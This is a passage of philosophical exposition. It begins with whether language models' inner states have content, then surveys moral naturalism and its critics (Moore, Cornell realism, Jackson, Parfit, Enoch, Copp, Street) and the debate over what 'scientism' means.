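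Philosophers have applied the same ideas to language models. In "The Vector Grounding Problem" (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether a model's inner states can be about the world when it has learned only from text. They argue that some can, even without a body or senses. When developers adjust a model using people's ratings, they select for answers that get things right, and this can give its inner states functions that concern the world. Fodor's worry about the frog seems to apply here too. Raters reward answers that are true and answers that *look* true to them, and where these always go together, it is hard to say which the model's states were selected for.

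### Whether function yields content at all

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think that these theorists have explained something real but are wrong to call it content. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that no naturalist has solved the "hard problem of content". Tree rings vary with the age of the tree, but they aren't claims about its age that could be true or false. In their view, adding a function doesn't change this. Selection can explain why a frog has a mechanism that aims its tongue at flies, but it doesn't follow that the frog takes anything to be so, truly or falsely. They agree that an animal's behaviour can be directed at things, but they think that content came only with shared human practices, above all language.

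Unlike Rosenberg, they don't deny that people have thoughts with content. Their complaint is similar to Tyler Burge's objection that teleosemanticists find representation in far too many places. Burge points out that being useful isn't the same as being accurate.

Defenders of teleosemantics can ask what more they need to provide. They have described states that are meant to occur in some circumstances but sometimes occur in others, where they lead to failure. Nicholas Shea argues that calling such states correct or incorrect is useful because it explains why animals succeed or fail. Hutto and Myin can answer that the explanation works just as well without those words. On their view, the frog went hungry because its detector fired when there was no food, and saying that the detector falsely represented food adds nothing. In the frog's case, the dispute seems to be about how much is required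 for a state to count as having "content".

The question matters more for human beings, because Hutto and Myin have to explain how people without any contentful thoughts could have started a language. Teaching someone a word normally requires some idea of what she is looking at and what she takes it to be. They think simpler kinds of attention and imitation, directed at things but without content, would have been enough to begin with. They may be right, but the cup experiment makes this harder to believe, because the infants could hardly speak and yet seem to have expected a flower in particular, and to have been wrong. Hutto and Myin would have to describe that expectation without saying what the infants expected.

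## Whether an ought can be a natural fact

Even if a theory of content could tell us what someone means by "you ought to help that dog", we would still have to ask what kind of fact, if any, makes the statement true. Moral naturalists say it is a natural fact that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) traces much of the view's appeal to the popular beliefs that everything is natural and that some things really are wrong. Philosophers have mostly argued about moral "oughts", but nearly all the arguments also apply to what people ought to believe.

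### Hume's gap and Moore's question

In 1740 David Hume complained that moral writers would spend a while saying what is the case and then suddenly start saying what ought to be. He asked how they got from one to the other. Philosophers usually take this as a rule about inference, that premises about what *is* never by themselves imply a conclusion about what *ought* to be. Someone who argues that a dog is in pain, so its owner ought to help it, needs another premise, such as that owners ought to help dogs in pain. (Sam Harris, who argues that science can determine human values, needs a premise of this kind too.)

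The rule doesn't show that there are no natural facts about what people ought to do. "There is water in the glass" doesn't imply "there is H2O in the glass" by logic alone either. We have to add that water is H2O, but we don't conclude from this that water is something more than H2O.

G. E. Moore's argument in *Principia Ethica* (1903) is about the added premise. Moore allowed that everything with a certain natural property might be good, but denied that this could be true by definition. Someone who asks "He's a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" hasn't understood the words, but "It's pleasant, but is it good?" is a sensible question, even if the answer is always yes. Moore thought the question would stay open whatever natural property replaced pleasantness, and concluded that goodness is not a natural property.

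People often run the two points together under Moore's phrase "the naturalistic fallacy", and *G.E. Moore's Open Question Argument Against The Naturalistic Fallacy* (2022) defines the phrase to cover both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* points out that the name is a poor one. Moore also accused people who define goodness as what God commands of committing the fallacy, and they are not naturalists. And inferring that beer is good because it is pleasant is not a fallacy if one already assumes that pleasant things are good. William Frankena argued in 1939 that Moore couldn't assume that defining "good" is a mistake, since that was the question at issue.

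In a more careful version of Moore's argument, questions like "This is pleasant, but is it good?" *seem* open to people who understand the words, and the best explanation is that they are open. But people can follow a rule of grammar all their lives and not recognise it when a linguist states it, so the correct definition of "good" might be just as hard to recognise. Expressivists instead explain the appearance by saying that someone can grant that a thing is pleasant without yet approving of it.

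Since the 1980s many naturalists have agreed with Moore that "good" can't be defined in natural terms, but argue that two terms can differ in meaning and still name the same property. "Water" and "H2O" do, though people understood the word "water" long before chemists discovered that water is H2O. If Moore's test showed that goodness isn't a natural property, it would also show that water isn't H2O.

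This removes an objection to naturalism but gives no reason to believe it. Chemists could identify water with H2O because they knew a good deal about what water does and found that H2O does it. To make a similar discovery about goodness, we would need to know what goodness does.

### Cornell realism

Richard Boyd, Nicholas Sturgeon and several others who worked or studied at Cornell University tried to describe what goodness does by comparing it to health. Doctors know what promotes health, such as food and clean water, and what it leads to, such as energy and a long life, even though nobody can see health the way they see the colour red. An alien could be healthy with a body very different from ours. On this view, goodness is also a complicated natural property that we know by its causes and effects. Pleasure and honesty contribute to it, and it tends to lead to flourishing lives and political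 peace.

Gilbert Harman argued in 1977 that moral facts don't explain anything we observe. When a physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber and thinks "there goes a proton", the best explanation of her thought includes a proton. When someone sees children tormenting a cat and thinks "that's wrong", her upbringing and psychology seem enough to explain her thought. Sturgeon answered that we often explain things by moral facts. He argued that the oppressiveness of slavery helps explain why the American anti-slavery movement grew between the Revolution and the Civil War.

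A critic can say that people's suffering and anger explain the movement against slavery, and would explain it even if slavery weren't wrong. The naturalist might reply with Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at something scarlet, "red" describes the cause better than "scarlet" does. Similarly, other forms of oppression would have provoked people too, so "oppressive" may describe the cause better than a list of particular cruelties. This makes it plausible that oppression is a cause, but it is less clear that the *wrongness* of oppression is one.

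Sturgeon held that moral facts are "nothing but natural facts", which is a reduction in one sense. But he didn't think we could necessarily identify goodness in non-moral terms. If asked which natural property goodness is, he could answer "goodness". This is consistent, though it won't satisfy anyone who wanted to know how to recognise goodness.

Boyd's theory of reference provides a way to look for it. He held that a moral word names whatever property causally regulates people's use of it, as H2O regulates our use of "water". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons attacked this theory in 1991 by adapting a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. When people there call it "water", they aren't making a mistake, because their word means XYZ.

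On *Moral* Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to praise, blame and decide what to do, but a different property regulates how they use the words. Suppose our use of "right" depends on what has the best results, and theirs depends on whether an act obeys certain rules. We say it is right to kill one person to save five, and they say it is wrong. If Boyd's theory is correct, both statements are true, and we disagree with them no more than a banker disagrees with a fisherman who says something different about "banks". Yet we do seem to disagree with them.

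Some naturalists reply that both communities' words refer to whichever nearby property is the most natural, in David Lewis's sense, so the communities are talking about the same thing after all. Matti Eklund doubts that this helps. If one community's word "tasty" picked out foods that share a chemical element, and another's did not, this wouldn't show that the first had better taste. Other defenders doubt that our intuitions about such distant cases are stable enough to settle anything. A naturalist could also say that the two communities clash over what to *do* even though both speak truly. This is probably the best description of the case for someone who keeps Boyd's theory, but anyone who accepts it concedes that natural facts don't settle the dispute people care about most.

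### Jackson's argument from supervenience

Frank Jackson thinks we can show that moral properties are natural without first finding out which natural properties they are. In *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) he speaks of "descriptive" properties, meaning those we can pick out without words like "good" and "ought".

1. There can be no moral difference without a descriptive difference.
2. Take a wrong act and describe it completely, including its circumstances and effects. By step 1, any act that fits this description must be wrong.
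3. Do the same for every possible wrong act and join the descriptions with "or". Every wrong act fits the resulting list, and every act that fits the list is wrong.
4. Fitting the list is a descriptive property, since every item on it is descriptive.
5. If two properties must always belong to exactly the same things, they are the same property.
6. So being wrong is the descriptive property of fitting the list.

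One can repeat the argument for any other normative property, and Streumer uses similar reasoning on the way to his error theory.

Most critics reject step 5, known as Intensionalism, for the reason Koons gave against Streumer in his triangle example. Metaphysicians still disagree about this premise, and it would be odd if the nature of right and wrong depended on whether it is true. Without step 5, Moore could have accepted everything up to step 4 and remained a non-naturalist.

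Step 4 is also open to doubt, because an endless list joined by "or" may not correspond to a real property. Jackson draws a comparison with baldness, which nobody finds mysterious even though perhaps infinitely many arrangements of hair count as bald. But those arrangements obviously have something in common, namely too little hair. A non-naturalist will say that wrong acts have their wrongness in common.

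A few philosophers, including Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, reject step 1. They think a world could match ours in every natural respect but have different moral laws. Naturalists can easily explain step 1, since if moral facts are natural facts, they can't vary while the natural facts stay the same. Most non-naturalists also accept step 1, but they need another way to explain it. Enoch and Russ Shafer-Landau appeal to moral laws that connect natural facts to moral ones, but we can then ask why those laws couldn't have been different.

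To find out which descriptive property wrongness is, Jackson would collect the moral principles that people would agree on after enough reflection and argument, which he calls "mature folk morality". These might include "pain is bad" and "if an act is wrong, there is a reason not to do it". He would replace "bad", "wrong" and "reason" with variables, and look for the properties that together make all the principles true. He can then reply to Moore that we can't yet tell whether pleasure is always good because we don't yet know what mature folk morality contains.

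Stephen Yablo objected to the word "mature". If it means only what people end up believing, they might end up believing something terrible. If it means what they would believe after reasoning *well*, the definition still contains a normative word. Jackson admits that his theory leads to relativism if people never come to agree, and he can only hope that they will.

### Too different to be the same

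Derek Parfit and David Enoch think that no investigation could show that a normative fact is a natural one. Parfit compared equating the two to equating rivers with sonnets, or heat with a shade of blue (Bedke 2020, *What Normativity Cannot Be*). We can reject these identities without evidence, because the concepts rule them out. Scientists can tell us what causes what, but statements about reasons concern what *counts in favour* of doing something. Enoch says that normative facts are "just too different" from natural ones.

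Everyone agrees that a river could not be a sonnet, but many philosophers who understand the word "reason" see nothing impossible in a normative fact being a natural fact. Parfit therefore needed an argument, and one he gave is the Triviality Objection. Suppose a naturalist says that being right *is* the property of minimising suffering.

1. If so, "acts that minimise suffering are right" states the same fact as "acts that minimise suffering minimise suffering".
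2. The second statement is trivial.
3. The first statement is not trivial, since people seriously disagree about it.
4. Two statements of the same fact can't differ in this way.
5. So being right is not the property of minimising suffering.

The obvious reply is to reject step 4, because "water is H2O" was an important discovery even though "water is water" was not. A non-naturalist can answer that the discovery was informative because it connected two sets of features, showing that the stuff that fills rivers and quenches thirst has a certain chemical structure. If "right" works the same way, there must be some feature by which we pick out rightness before we learn what rightness is, and the non-naturalist will say that this feature is normative. Boyd would say that it is a causal role, and Jackson that it is a place in a network of principles. So the question is again whether Boyd's and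 Jackson's accounts leave something out.

Enoch also argues directly for irreducibly normative truths. As Worsnip explains, Enoch starts from the idea that we are entitled to believe in some things because we can't explain the world without them. Electrons are a standard example. Enoch thinks we can't *deliberate* without normative truths. Someone deciding whether to leave her job is trying to find out which choice is better, not picking one as she might pick between two identical tins of soup. If we can't help deliberating, Enoch argues, we are entitled to believe in what deliberation requires.

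It isn't clear why needing a belief should be evidence that it is true. A lost hiker may be unable to go on unless she believes there is a village over the next hill, but her need doesn't make a village more likely. Even if deliberation requires truths about what is better, Enoch still has to show that those truths couldn't be natural facts.

### Copp's defence of naturalism

In *Just too different* (2020), David Copp, who has defended moral naturalism for decades, tries to explain away Enoch's intuition by distinguishing concepts from properties. We use different concepts to think about reasons than to think about weather or economics, and no definition connects them. That may be why the facts seem so different, but two very different concepts can refer to the same property.

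Mark Schroeder has proposed a similar diagnosis. He thinks a person has a reason to do something if it would help satisfy one of her desires, and that we can define every other normative notion in terms of reasons. Normative words would then be closely linked in meaning to one another but not to the words of science, so ethics would look like a separate realm even if it wasn't. Enoch replies that ethics would also look like a separate realm if it were one. If both are right, the intuition that ethics is separate gives little support to either side.

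*Ethical naturalism and the problem of normativity* (Copp, 2024) replies to Hume's gap, the open question argument, and objections from Parfit and Enoch. According to UC Davis, Copp's university, the book argues that naturalists are better placed than their rivals to explain what normativity is. Copp's own theory, pluralist-teleology, holds that people everywhere face certain problems, such as how to live together without constant conflict, and that some sets of rules would help them cope better than others. Roughly, an act is morally wrong if the rules that would best deal with the problem of living together forbid it. Other problems, such as the need for reliable information, give rise to other kinds of "ought".

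Copp's theory improves on Quine's engineering account, which made each "ought" depend on a goal. For Copp, a man who enjoys cruelty still ought not to be cruel, because the problem of living together doesn't go away when he stops caring about it. The man can admit that the best rules forbid cruelty and still ask why he should follow them. Copp can answer that morally he should, that his own interests may conflict with morality, and that no further "ought" settles the conflict. Non-naturalists think the man was asking about that further "ought".

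Copp's reply, a good one, is that non-naturalists haven't explained it either. In *Morality in a natural world*, Copp (2019) says that those who treat moral properties as one of a kind "appear simply to postulate normativity". Why anyone should care about a fact outside nature is at least as puzzling as why anyone should care about a fact about social rules. In *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, Chappell answers that this misunderstands what the non-natural properties are for. A non-naturalist can say that we should care about the dog's pain, and that the non-natural fact is just that its pain is a reason to help. This makes non-naturalism easier to accept, but it doesn't explain how anyone could find out about such facts.

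### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain this in a way that fits with evolution. A realist, in her sense, believes that some truths about what is good, or what we have reason to do, don't depend on anybody's values, including those they would have after careful reflection. Unlike Plantinga, Street doesn't question whether our minds are reliable in general, and she takes evolutionary biology as a premise.

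Nearly everywhere, people think that survival is worth pursuing, that their own children have a special claim on them and that they should repay help. Hardly anyone thinks we owe more to strangers than to our own children, or that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Natural selection explains this pattern well. It probably acted on simple tendencies, such as an urge to feed one's young, rather than on full moral judgments, which people don't inherit. We share some of these tendencies with chimpanzees. If we had evolved like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered opinions about infanticide would probably be different.

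A realist has to say how these evolutionary pressures are related to the truth about value.

**There is no relation.** In that case, Street says, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine our course. We might arrive, but only by luck, so most of our value judgments are probably wrong. Reflection can't correct them, because we can only test some of our values against others, and selection has influenced those too.

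If the realist accepts that there is a relation between the evolutionary influences on our values and the truths about value, they will say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise those truths. Street thinks this is bad science. Noticing a fire or a predator helps us survive, but a non-natural fact can't harm anyone. It is simpler to suppose that ancestors who valued their children looked after them, and so left more descendants. This also explains why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders, which many of us now think is a mistake. If selection had favoured us for seeing the truth, we would need some other explanation of that tendency.

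Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that natural selection tracked moral truth and argues that the main objections to it fail. But most non-naturalists think moral facts have no effects, so they can hardly say that those facts helped anybody survive, and they need some other relation between moral facts and selection.

### The third-factor reply

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, proposes an explanation of how normative beliefs could match normative truths. Two things can match without either affecting the other if something else explains both. Two clocks agree, for example, because the same person set them. Enoch assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. If so, parents do something at least somewhat good when they feed their child, because it helps the child survive.

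1. Feeding the child helps it survive.
2. Because it helps the child survive, selection pushed our ancestors toward thinking it good to feed their children.
3. Because it helps the child survive, and survival is good, feeding the child really is good, other things being equal.
4. So the parents' belief is true, and not by luck.

The third factor is that feeding the child helps it survive. This fact explains why the parents think feeding it is good and, given the assumption, why it *is* good. The moral fact didn't have to cause anything. People can then reason from true beliefs like this one to others that selection never favoured.

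The usual complaint is that Enoch assumes that survival is good, which is the sort of belief Street has called into question. He can reply that we couldn't defend our eyesight without using it either. That is true, but when we investigate our eyes we sometimes discover that they mislead us, whereas the third-factor reply would work for almost any evolved values. Selection might have led intelligent insects to think it good to die for the colony and bad to outlive their usefulness. They could assume that the colony's success is all that matters and show in the same four steps that their beliefs are true. If they and we disagree about when to die, at least one side is wrong, and the explanation doesn't help us tell which. The third-factor reply does show that realism is consistent with evolution, which Street denied.

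Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to do without the assumption. He argues that the realist can accept one horn of the dilemma if a certain normative claim is true and the other if it is false, and concludes that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. This may be right about realism, but someone who doesn't know whether the claim is true still doesn't know whether to trust her values.

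Realists often prefer to start from pain, since it is harder to doubt that pain is bad than that survival is good. Street replies that some patients, after taking certain drugs, say they still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. If the sensation is still pain, it isn't obvious that it is still bad. If it counts as pain only when the patient minds it, its badness depends on an attitude. But a realist can accept this, because minding a pain isn't a judgment about value. She can say that a sensation is bad when the person having it dislikes it, whatever anyone *believes* about what is good. Her view is then less independent of human attitudes than the one Street attacks, but many people would still call it realism.

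### Why naturalists have less to explain

A naturalist can accept the second horn without proposing bad science. Copp argues that evolution inclined us to approve of what helps people cooperate. If being good just *is* helping people cooperate, then we approve of good things because they are good, and it is easy to see how noticing them benefited our ancestors.

Street answers that this only moves the problem, because we still have to know that goodness is helping people cooperate rather than, say, helping one's own family prosper. Naturalists such as Sturgeon would decide this by finding the theory that best fits our considered moral judgments, but natural selection has influenced those judgments too. It is even harder to see how knowing which natural property goodness is could have helped our ancestors.

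How much this matters depends on what fixes the identity. On Peter Railton's account, what is good for a person is what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Railton imagines a traveller, Lonnie, who feels terrible and doesn't realise he is dehydrated. Drinking water is good for him because he would want himself to drink if he knew. If evolution had given Lonnie different wants, different things would have been good for him, so it is no coincidence that his wants are a fair guide to what is good for him. Street does not object to such views, which she classes as antirealist.

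Boyd's theory also makes the match unsurprising, since "good" names whatever our use of the word responds to. But creatures with a different history could use the word for something else. Street objects that there would then be no standard, independent of their attitudes and ours, for judging whose sense of "good" was better, and she thinks realists wanted such a standard. A naturalist who insists on one has to explain how we could know what it is, and so faces much the same difficulty as Parfit and Enoch.

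Timothy Williamson defends the naturalists on this point in *Good as Usual* (2025), though he rejects reduction himself. He argues that both communities could be stating truths that don't depend on what they think, since the communities determine only which truths their words express. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, accepts this but thinks it doesn't solve the practical problem. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth could know everything about what she ought to do, and everything about what she "ought" to do in the local sense. If she ought to kill one person to save five, but in the local sense "ought" not to, she still has to decide whether to do it.

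One can object that she has answered her question, since she knows that she *ought* to kill the one. But the locals can say the same about their "ought", and Clarke-Doane argues that further facts, such as which property is more natural or which choice is rational, only raise the question again. If he is right, non-naturalists are no better off than naturalists, because she would still have to decide what to do about a fact outside nature. Only expressivists avoid this problem, because they think that for her to conclude that she ought to do it is already to plan to do it.

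## What scientism means and who holds it

Sam Harris thinks science can determine human values, and Alex Rosenberg thinks it shows that there are no facts about value. Critics accuse both of scientism. Rosenberg doesn't mind the label, but most people use it as an insult, often without making clear what error they mean.

The word "scientism" was originally neutral. According to Haack (2012), in *Six Signs of Scientism*, it meant "the habit and mode of expression of a man of science" in the mid-nineteenth century. Mizrahi, in *For and Against Scientism*, gives two other early uses. In 1871 Stephen Pearl Andrews, who was devising a universal scientific language, defined scientism as the spirit or principle of science. A year later Henry Day used the word for a doctrine he rejected, that mind and matter are the same thing.

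By the early twentieth century the word "scientism" had taken on a negative tone, and the economist Friedrich Hayek did much to spread that usage. In a 1942 essay he attacked people who studied society by "slavish imitation of the method and language of science". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought social scientists should fit their methods to their own problems, and he worried that admiration for the "hard" sciences would limit them to the tools of physicists, chemists and biologists. A physicist could describe every coin and banknote in a country without finding out what makes them money, which depends on how people treat them.

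Religious writers also took up the word. In 1954 one of them, H. Richard Rasmusson, called scientism a cult that had made a religion out of science. By the 1990s philosophers were using the word to defend their own subject. When scientists such as Stephen Hawking said that philosophy was useless, some philosophers called this scientism.

### Haack's six signs

Susan Haack, a British philosopher who has written a book defending science, defines scientism as an "over-enthusiastic and uncritically deferential attitude towards science" and lists six signs of it.

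1. Using "scientific" as a term of praise. Universities offer degrees in "Mortuary Science", while physics departments feel no need to insist that physics is a science.
2. Borrowing scientific trappings for show. David Abrahamson's "Second Law of Criminal Behavior" is C = (T + S)/R, where a criminal act is a person's criminal tendencies plus his situation, divided by his resistance. It is hard to see how anyone could add a tendency to a situation.
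3. Worrying too much about where science ends and pseudo-science begins. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if observation could refute it. For years he denied that the theory of evolution was scientific, and then he changed his mind.
4. Looking for a single "scientific method". Haack thinks all serious empirical inquirers guess at an answer and check it, whatever their subject. Scientists have added many special techniques, but no one technique belongs to all the sciences.
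5. Expecting scientists to answer questions outside science. Environmental scientists can predict what a dam would do to a river, but their results can't by themselves tell us whether to build it.
6. Denying the worth of other kinds of inquiry, such as history or legal scholarship, or of other activities, such as poetry.

Haack doesn't object to borrowing scientific tools that work, such as the cyclotron historians have used to compare the ink in early printed Bibles.

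Pereyra Rabanal (2020) defends scientism in *Scientism after its Discontents* and replies that Haack's first two signs of it are just bad arguing. For example, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan decorated his work with topology, and his critics called it nonsense, not scientism. That is fair, but Haack offers these as signs of an attitude, and signs can be fallible. Pereyra Rabanal also says that music and cooking can't be in competition with science because they make no factual claims. Haack could agree, since her sixth sign is thinking less of such activities because they aren't science.

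Haack's fifth sign of scientism is the most important and the hardest to apply. David Copp, who thinks moral facts are natural facts, need not accept that whether to build a dam is a question beyond the sciences. Haack would have to show that he is wrong about ethics before she could show that his view is scientistic.

### Whether the word begs the question

If scientism is by definition *excessive* trust in science, nobody can defend it. Mizrahi (2017), in *What's so bad about Scientism?*, complains that philosophers who accuse others of scientism therefore beg the question against their critics and turn the debate into one about a word. René van Woudenberg and his co-editors, who are themselves critical of scientism, also point out that nobody will recognise their own view in this definition, because nobody thinks their own trust in science is excessive.

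In *Scientism Schmientism* (Blog of the APA, 2020), the philosopher Maarten Boudry distinguishes two ways to use the word "scientism". We can use it as a term of abuse, like "pseudoscience", and ask whether anything deserves it. Or we can use it for a view about the scope of science, and ask whether there are good arguments for that view.

Haack knowingly defines scientism as a fault. She calls it a "trivial verbal truth" that we should avoid it, and says the substantial question is when deference to science goes too far. This is a reasonable way to use a word. "Gullible" means too ready to believe things, so nobody defends being gullible, but it is still useful to call someone gullible if we can back it up. Mizrahi's complaint applies to people who use the charge of scientism in place of an argument, and Haack makes the same complaint about defenders of religion who dismiss their critics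 as "scientistic" without answering them.

Vrahimis (2023), in *Algorithmic Opinion Mining and the History of Philosophy*, argues that we can keep both senses. In the critical sense, scientism means using scientific methods where they don't apply. Even someone who thinks science can answer every answerable question can agree that this happens. It would be a mistake, for example, to run an experiment to find out whether all triangles have three sides. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Science Unlimited?*, a collection Boudry co-edited, describes the main danger similarly, as treating one methodology as universally right and using it on subjects it doesn't suit. Hayek had the same worry, and one can share it without thinking that scientists should leave any subject alone.

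### Kinds of scientism

To ask whether scientism is true, we need a version that somebody could accept, and several philosophers have listed candidates. Mikael Stenmark, a Swedish philosopher of religion, described one as the attempt to extend the methods of natural science to other academic disciplines. The Dutch philosopher Rik Peels calls this kind "academic" scientism and divides it in two. On the methodological version, historians, for example, do respectable work only if they adopt the methods of natural scientists, while on the eliminative version they can add nothing to our knowledge whatever they do. Peels contrasts both with "universal" scientism, which extends science beyond academia to questions about what exists, what we can know and how to live.

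Mizrahi's own scheme is simpler.

| Kind of thesis | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemological | Scientific knowledge is the only knowledge we have | Scientific knowledge is the best knowledge we have |
| Methodological | Only scientific methods produce knowledge | Scientific methods produce knowledge better than others do |
| Metaphysical | Science is the only guide to what is real | Science is the best guide to what is real |

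On the strong view, only psychologists can teach us how the human mind works, so we learn nothing about it from Molière or Stendhal. On the weak view, we can learn from Molière, but we learn more, or more reliably, from psychologists. The metaphysical row is oddly named, because the claim that science is our best guide to reality is about how we find things out. It doesn't rule out the existence of things that science can't discover.

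The labels also vary between authors. Peels uses "strong" for reducing a subject to one natural science, such as physics, and "weak" for reducing it to the natural sciences in general. Bryant, in *The Supposed Spectre of Scientism*, uses "moderate" for the view that science is the *best* source of knowledge, and "weak" for the view that it is an excellent source compared with others, which hardly anyone would deny. She adds disciplinary scientism, the view that science will or should absorb or replace other fields.

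What scientism means also depends on what counts as science. In English the word usually suggests physics, chemistry and biology, but the German *Wissenschaft* also covers history and philology. *How Not to Criticise Scientism* (Hietanen, Turunen and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides epistemological scientism into narrow versions, which count only the natural sciences, and broad ones, which also count at least some of the human sciences. The paper classifies the following people on this basis.

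| | Narrow: natural sciences | Broad: human sciences too |
|---|---|---|
| Strong: the only source of knowledge | Alex Rosenberg | W. V. Quine, B. F. Skinner, Jerry Coyne, James Ladyman and Don Ross |
| Weak: the best source of knowledge | Peter Atkins, Moti Mizrahi | Maarten Boudry |

Rosenberg and Quine differ much more than the word "strong" suggests. Quine told an interviewer that he accepted scientism in the sense that "science is our only route to knowledge and truth". But he counted history, economics and philosophy as sciences, and thought a scientist was a more careful version of everybody else. So for Quine, a good historian of the French Revolution has scientific knowledge. Rosenberg thinks we don't have to take the humanities seriously, except as symptoms.

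Some of the classifications are doubtful. Mizrahi counts psychology and sociology as sciences, so his view isn't really narrow. Boudry doesn't call himself a supporter of scientism, and the full title of his post says that there are no ways of knowing apart from science "broadly construed", which sounds strong, not weak. Ladyman told Hietanen and colleagues that he accepted none of the four positions. He thinks natural scientists can study anything that can be studied, though their methods may not be the best for it.

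### The scientistic stance

Ladyman and Ross, who wrote *Every Thing Must Go* (2007) with David Spurrett and John Collier, are the best-known philosophers after Rosenberg to call their own view scientism. They object to metaphysicians who rely on intuition or school-level physics to decide what the world is like. They think any claim about objective reality should be motivated by the results of scientific institutions. They also give physics priority over the other sciences, at least in the sense that explanations in those sciences should be consistent with it.

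Ladyman and Ross describe their scientism as a *stance*, a policy for forming beliefs, which combines an empiricist's respect for observation with a materialist's deference to physics about what exists. Alyssa Ney similarly treats physicalism as an attitude rather than a thesis. A policy can't be true or false, so a critic can't refute it just by pointing to an exception. But Peels replies that anyone who takes up a stance is committed to at least one thesis, that we should take it up. He seems to be right, and Ladyman and Ross give reasons for their stance, so critics can dispute both the thesis and the reasons.

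Ross and Ladyman both respect work done outside the laboratory. Ross says that philosophers who declare the social sciences doomed look ridiculous, and Ladyman has defended what he calls "humane scientism", which makes room for the arts and humanities.

### Whether critics have the right target

Hietanen and colleagues complain that critics nearly always attack the narrow and strong version, which is the easiest to attack, and treat Ladyman, Ross, Skinner and Richard Dawkins as if they held it. Hietanen and colleagues think Rosenberg is the only well-known philosopher or scientist who clearly holds it. Others have said similar things only in popular books, where authors may exaggerate to sell copies. Dawkins, for instance, has written that science is the only way to understand the real world, but he also thinks that some science can be done in an armchair and that some philosophers count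 as scientists.

Stenmark (2022), in *Secular Worldviews*, describes scientism as the view that only science, meaning more or less the natural sciences, gives us genuine knowledge. He cites Jaegwon Kim and Wilfrid Sellars alongside Rosenberg and Dawkins. But in the line he quotes, Kim is describing what naturalists seem to believe, and Kim himself argued that psychology can't replace the study of justification. Sellars treated science as the final authority only on describing and explaining the world, not on what makes someone a person.

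On the other hand, Hietanen and colleagues too readily set popular books aside for not being carefully argued. Far more people read Dawkins than read Ladyman. Philosophers have good reason to say what is wrong with a crude view if it is widely believed, provided they don't attribute it to people who hold a subtler one.

### Naturalism without scientism, and the reverse

Stenmark's main point holds despite these doubts about his examples. He argues that atheists have at least two naturalistic worldviews to choose from, scientism and secular humanism. A secular humanist is an ontological naturalist, since she believes that there is no God and that everything ultimately consists of matter. But she rejects even weak scientism, because she believes that we understand people by meeting them as persons, and that historians and novelists can give us knowledge of human life that no natural scientist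 could.

Liberal naturalists such as Mario De Caro and David Macarthur are harder to classify. They deny that scientific understanding is the only kind, so they reject strong scientism. But Stenmark attributes to them the view that science gives us the best or most reliable knowledge, which is weak scientism on Mizrahi's definitions.

One can also accept scientism without being an ontological naturalist. Someone who thinks that science is the only source of knowledge can believe in God purely on faith. He believes in something beyond nature, but this is consistent with strong scientism because he doesn't claim to know that God exists. Someone else might think that science is our only guide to reality but will probably never reveal a good deal of it. Scientism is much closer to *methodological* naturalism, but the two differ, because a philosopher can let scientific results constrain her work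 and still think she knows some things that no scientist has established.

### Why philosophers are hostile to it

In *The Scientism Debate*, Mizrahi (2019) set out to test two explanations of philosophers' hostility to scientism. One is that philosophers fear losing students to the sciences. If so, they should write more about scientism when fewer students take philosophy degrees. He counted the philosophy publications containing the word "scientism" in JSTOR, a database of journals and books, and compared the counts with the number of American degrees in philosophy and religious studies between 1970 and 2016. The correlation was practically zero (0.005).

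The other explanation is that philosophers see scientism as a threat to armchair philosophy, which relies on reflection alone. If so, the word "scientism" should appear more often as interest grows in "experimental philosophy", in which philosophers run their own surveys and experiments. From 2008 to 2019, the correlation between the two terms was 0.85.

That figure is high, but it rests on only twelve years, and Mizrahi counted the publications that used each term instead of calculating their share of the total. If JSTOR holds more philosophy from some years than from others, both counts will rise and fall together. The last year wasn't over when his article appeared, so both counts for that year were bound to be low.

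Bryant objects that using the word "scientism" doesn't show that an author feels threatened. Mizrahi responded by using a program to score the positive and negative words in the titles and abstracts of 30 articles. Two of the articles were by Vrahimis, who protests that he was reporting what Wittgenstein, Heidegger and Max Horkheimer thought of scientism, not giving his own opinion. A program that scores single words can't distinguish the two. Vrahimis reasonably suggests reading the articles instead.

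Petri Turunen and colleagues propose instead that the hostility began as a reaction to the New Atheists, as Vrahimis notes. The New Atheists wrote a series of best-selling attacks on religion, beginning with one by Harris in 2004, and several of them appealed to the authority of science. This explanation fits critics' frequent quotation of popular books, but Mizrahi's counts give it little support. "Scientism" appeared in 123 philosophy publications in 1995–96, well before either New Atheism or the recent experimental movement. The figure was 127 in 2005–06, and it then stayed between 56 and 84 in every period up to 2015–16. In religious studies it rose from 32 in 2011–12 to 62 in 2014–15, but that is rather late for a reaction to the New Atheists. They may still have made philosophers angrier about scientism without making them mention it more often.

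An older precedent dates from 1913, during the dispute over psychologism, when 107 German-speaking philosophers petitioned three governments to stop giving philosophy posts to experimental psychologists. They were worried about both methods and jobs, so Mizrahi may have been too quick to separate the two.

### Whether there is anything to fear

Bryant asks what else would have to be true for scientism to harm philosophers. Even if science is the only source of knowledge, one needs a further premise to conclude that philosophers don't deserve their posts.

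1. Philosophy isn't part of science, or differs from it in whatever way matters for gaining knowledge.
2. Philosophers produce nothing else of value in a university, such as understanding or well-supported belief.
3. Academics deserve their posts only if they produce something of value there.

Quine would reject the first assumption. The second is hard to believe, because philosophers do something useful when they clear up a confusion or teach students to notice a bad argument, even if they discover nothing.

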